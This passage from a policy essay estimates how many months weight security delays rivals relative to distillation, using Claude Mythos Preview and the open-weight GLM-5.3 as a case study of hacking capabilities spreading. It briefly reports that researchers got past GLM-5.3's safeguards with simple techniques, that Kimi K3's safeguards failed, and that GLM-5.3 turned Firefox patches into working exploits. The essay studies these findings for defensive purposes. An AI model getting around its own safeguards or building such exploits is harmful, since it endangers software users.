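If distillation made its chips three times as productive, the lag would fall to between five and six months. But a company with three-tenths of the leaders' compute would have the same lag without distillation. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer really has, so they usually cannot tell from the lag whether it used distillation.

### What weight security buys, in months

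Suppose a developer finishes a model today. Three numbers, all in months, give a first estimate of how much time it gains by keeping the weights safe:

- r is the time until it releases the model to customers.
- d is the further time a distiller needs to produce something comparable.
- s is the time until a thief could have the stolen model running.

A rival gets a comparable model after r + d months through distillation, or after s months through theft. Preventing the theft therefore delays the rival by at most r + d − s months, or not at all if that number is negative.

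Epoch AI's four-month average can stand in for d, although it reflects every route that followers use. The values of s below are guesses, one for a thief already inside the company and one for a thief who needs half a year.

| Case | r | d | s | Distilled copy arrives | Stolen copy arrives | Security buys at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release, fast theft | 1 | 4 | 1 | Month 5 | Month 1 | 4 months |
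| Quick release, slow theft | 1 | 4 | 6 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Nothing |
| Internal for a year, fast theft | 12 | 4 | 1 | Month 16 | Month 1 | 15 months |
| Internal for a year, slow theft | 12 | 4 | 6 | Month 16 | Month 6 | 10 months |

The measured lags imply values of d from about two to ten months. If theft is fast, security would then delay outsiders by 2 to 10 months for a model that is released quickly, and by 13 to 21 months for one that stays internal for a year. Each month that a developer keeps a model internal adds a month to the delay that security can provide, because outsiders can get the model during that time only by stealing it.

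This calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly that the distilled copy may be weaker than the original. If it is, the formula understates how much security protects. For a skill the developer refuses to sell, d could be very long.

It also leaves out rivals who reach the same level by their own research. If such a rival needs i months, security delays it by at most min(r + d, i) − s months. When i is 6 and the developer keeps the model internal for a year, security adds up to 5 months of delay instead of 15. A distiller also does not need this developer's model if another company already sells one as good.

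Without stolen weights, people who can neither distil nor train a model have to wait until someone publishes comparable ones. A violent group with a few rented chips may gain nothing from a copy distilled by the developer's well-funded rival unless the rival releases it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model was unusually good at building exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

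Anthropic did not expect the advantage to last. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. According to the think tank CFR, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind in building a comparable model. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI counted it and Anthropic's model among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

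Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights within weeks, so anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

How similar the two models were depends on the measure. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Barry's lag of six to seven months is harder to interpret because it could be counted back from two different dates. Counting from GLM-5.3's release would put the model level with closed models from before Mythos Preview, while counting from October, when the analysis appeared, would make GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview about equal.

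Mythos Preview shows why i belongs in the calculation. Anthropic never put the model on general sale, so r + d alone would give its security almost unlimited value. Measured from the announcement, i is just under five months and s is one month, so security gained a little under four months. The true figure is somewhat higher if Anthropic finished the model well before announcing it.

Project Glasswing's members used those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic publication (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). If someone had stolen the weights in April, attackers could have been looking for the same flaws at the same time.

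### Is theft still the gravest route?

Theft is still the only way to get a complete frontier model at once without its developer's consent, and a thief could take even a model that customers have never seen. A model able to do AI research would be especially valuable to steal, because it would also help the thief build the next one. This would make the distinction that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw between having a capability and being able to build more less clear. The thief would still need many chips, because a research workforce consists of many copies of the model working at once.

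On the other hand, a stolen model may reach very few people. An intelligence service that had taken Mythos Preview would have had good reason to keep it secret, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the British and American institutes had similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

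Whether theft or open release is worse therefore depends on how far ahead the stolen model is and who takes it. A hostile state that stole a model a year ahead of anything public could do great damage before others caught up. If a comparable open model is a few weeks away, its release will probably be worse than the theft, because it also reaches criminals who could not have stolen the weights.

### Whether extreme security is worth its cost

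Sceptics of SL5 can point out that a company that sells its best model within a month gains perhaps four months by preventing theft, and that doing so costs money and slows research.

Suppose strict security slows research by 10%, an invented figure, so the company loses 1.2 months of its lead each year. If it would lose four months to a theft, security makes up for the slowdown only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points. For a model kept internal for a year, where the company would lose 15 months, 8 points would be enough.

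However, the developer cannot wait to see which case applies. SL5 may take years to build, but a company that finds in testing that its new model is too dangerous to release needs that security the same day. The calculation also covers only the lead over rivals, and a theft that let someone kill thousands of people would be a disaster even if the lead didn't shrink.

This is a good reason to build strong protection in advance, but not to apply it to everything. A company could keep its most dangerous unreleased models in a small, isolated system and protect the ones it already sells less strictly. Its researchers would then work under the worst restrictions only some of the time. But the isolated models would be the newest ones, which researchers most want to use.

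### Misuse by people who already have access

Weight security keeps out people who are not supposed to have the model, but it does not stop a company's leaders, or a government that takes control of the company, from using the model to gain power over everyone else. Anyone who considers this the greater danger will find weight security a poor use of effort. It could even increase that danger by ensuring that nobody else has a comparable system.

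Refusals do not solve this problem either, because a company's leaders can have staff train a version that obeys them. More promising remedies are outside oversight, legal limits on what governments may do with such systems, and rules that prevent any one person from changing a model in secret.

But those rules would achieve little if an insider could copy the weights and run them somewhere else. Some defences against theft also restrict insiders. Two-party control makes it harder for one employee to misuse a model alone, and an outside reviewer can examine records of every use. These defences are much weaker against a chief executive who can replace the security team, and weaker still against a government acting under its own laws. Preventing authorised misuse therefore requires other safeguards as well as securing the weights.

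### Using the delay to adapt

If others will match any model within months, the delay is useful mainly for what people do during it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and Project Glasswing used it for that purpose.

Z.ai objected to leaving that preparation to a few chosen companies, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. The complaint is reasonable because much of the world's software depends on people who were not among Anthropic's partners. An open release helps them, but it also gives attackers the same tools at the same time.

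Finding a flaw early also doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on repairs to the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent out. The model worked out the flaws from the repairs and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Software companies may therefore have to deliver repairs much faster, or keep the details private until most users have the repairs.

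Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert noted that by early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Defenders can also adapt more easily to software threats than to some others. A company can repair a browser within days of learning about a flaw. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen normally takes far longer than five months, so a delay like the one for Mythos Preview would help much less if the dangerous ability were designing biological weapons.
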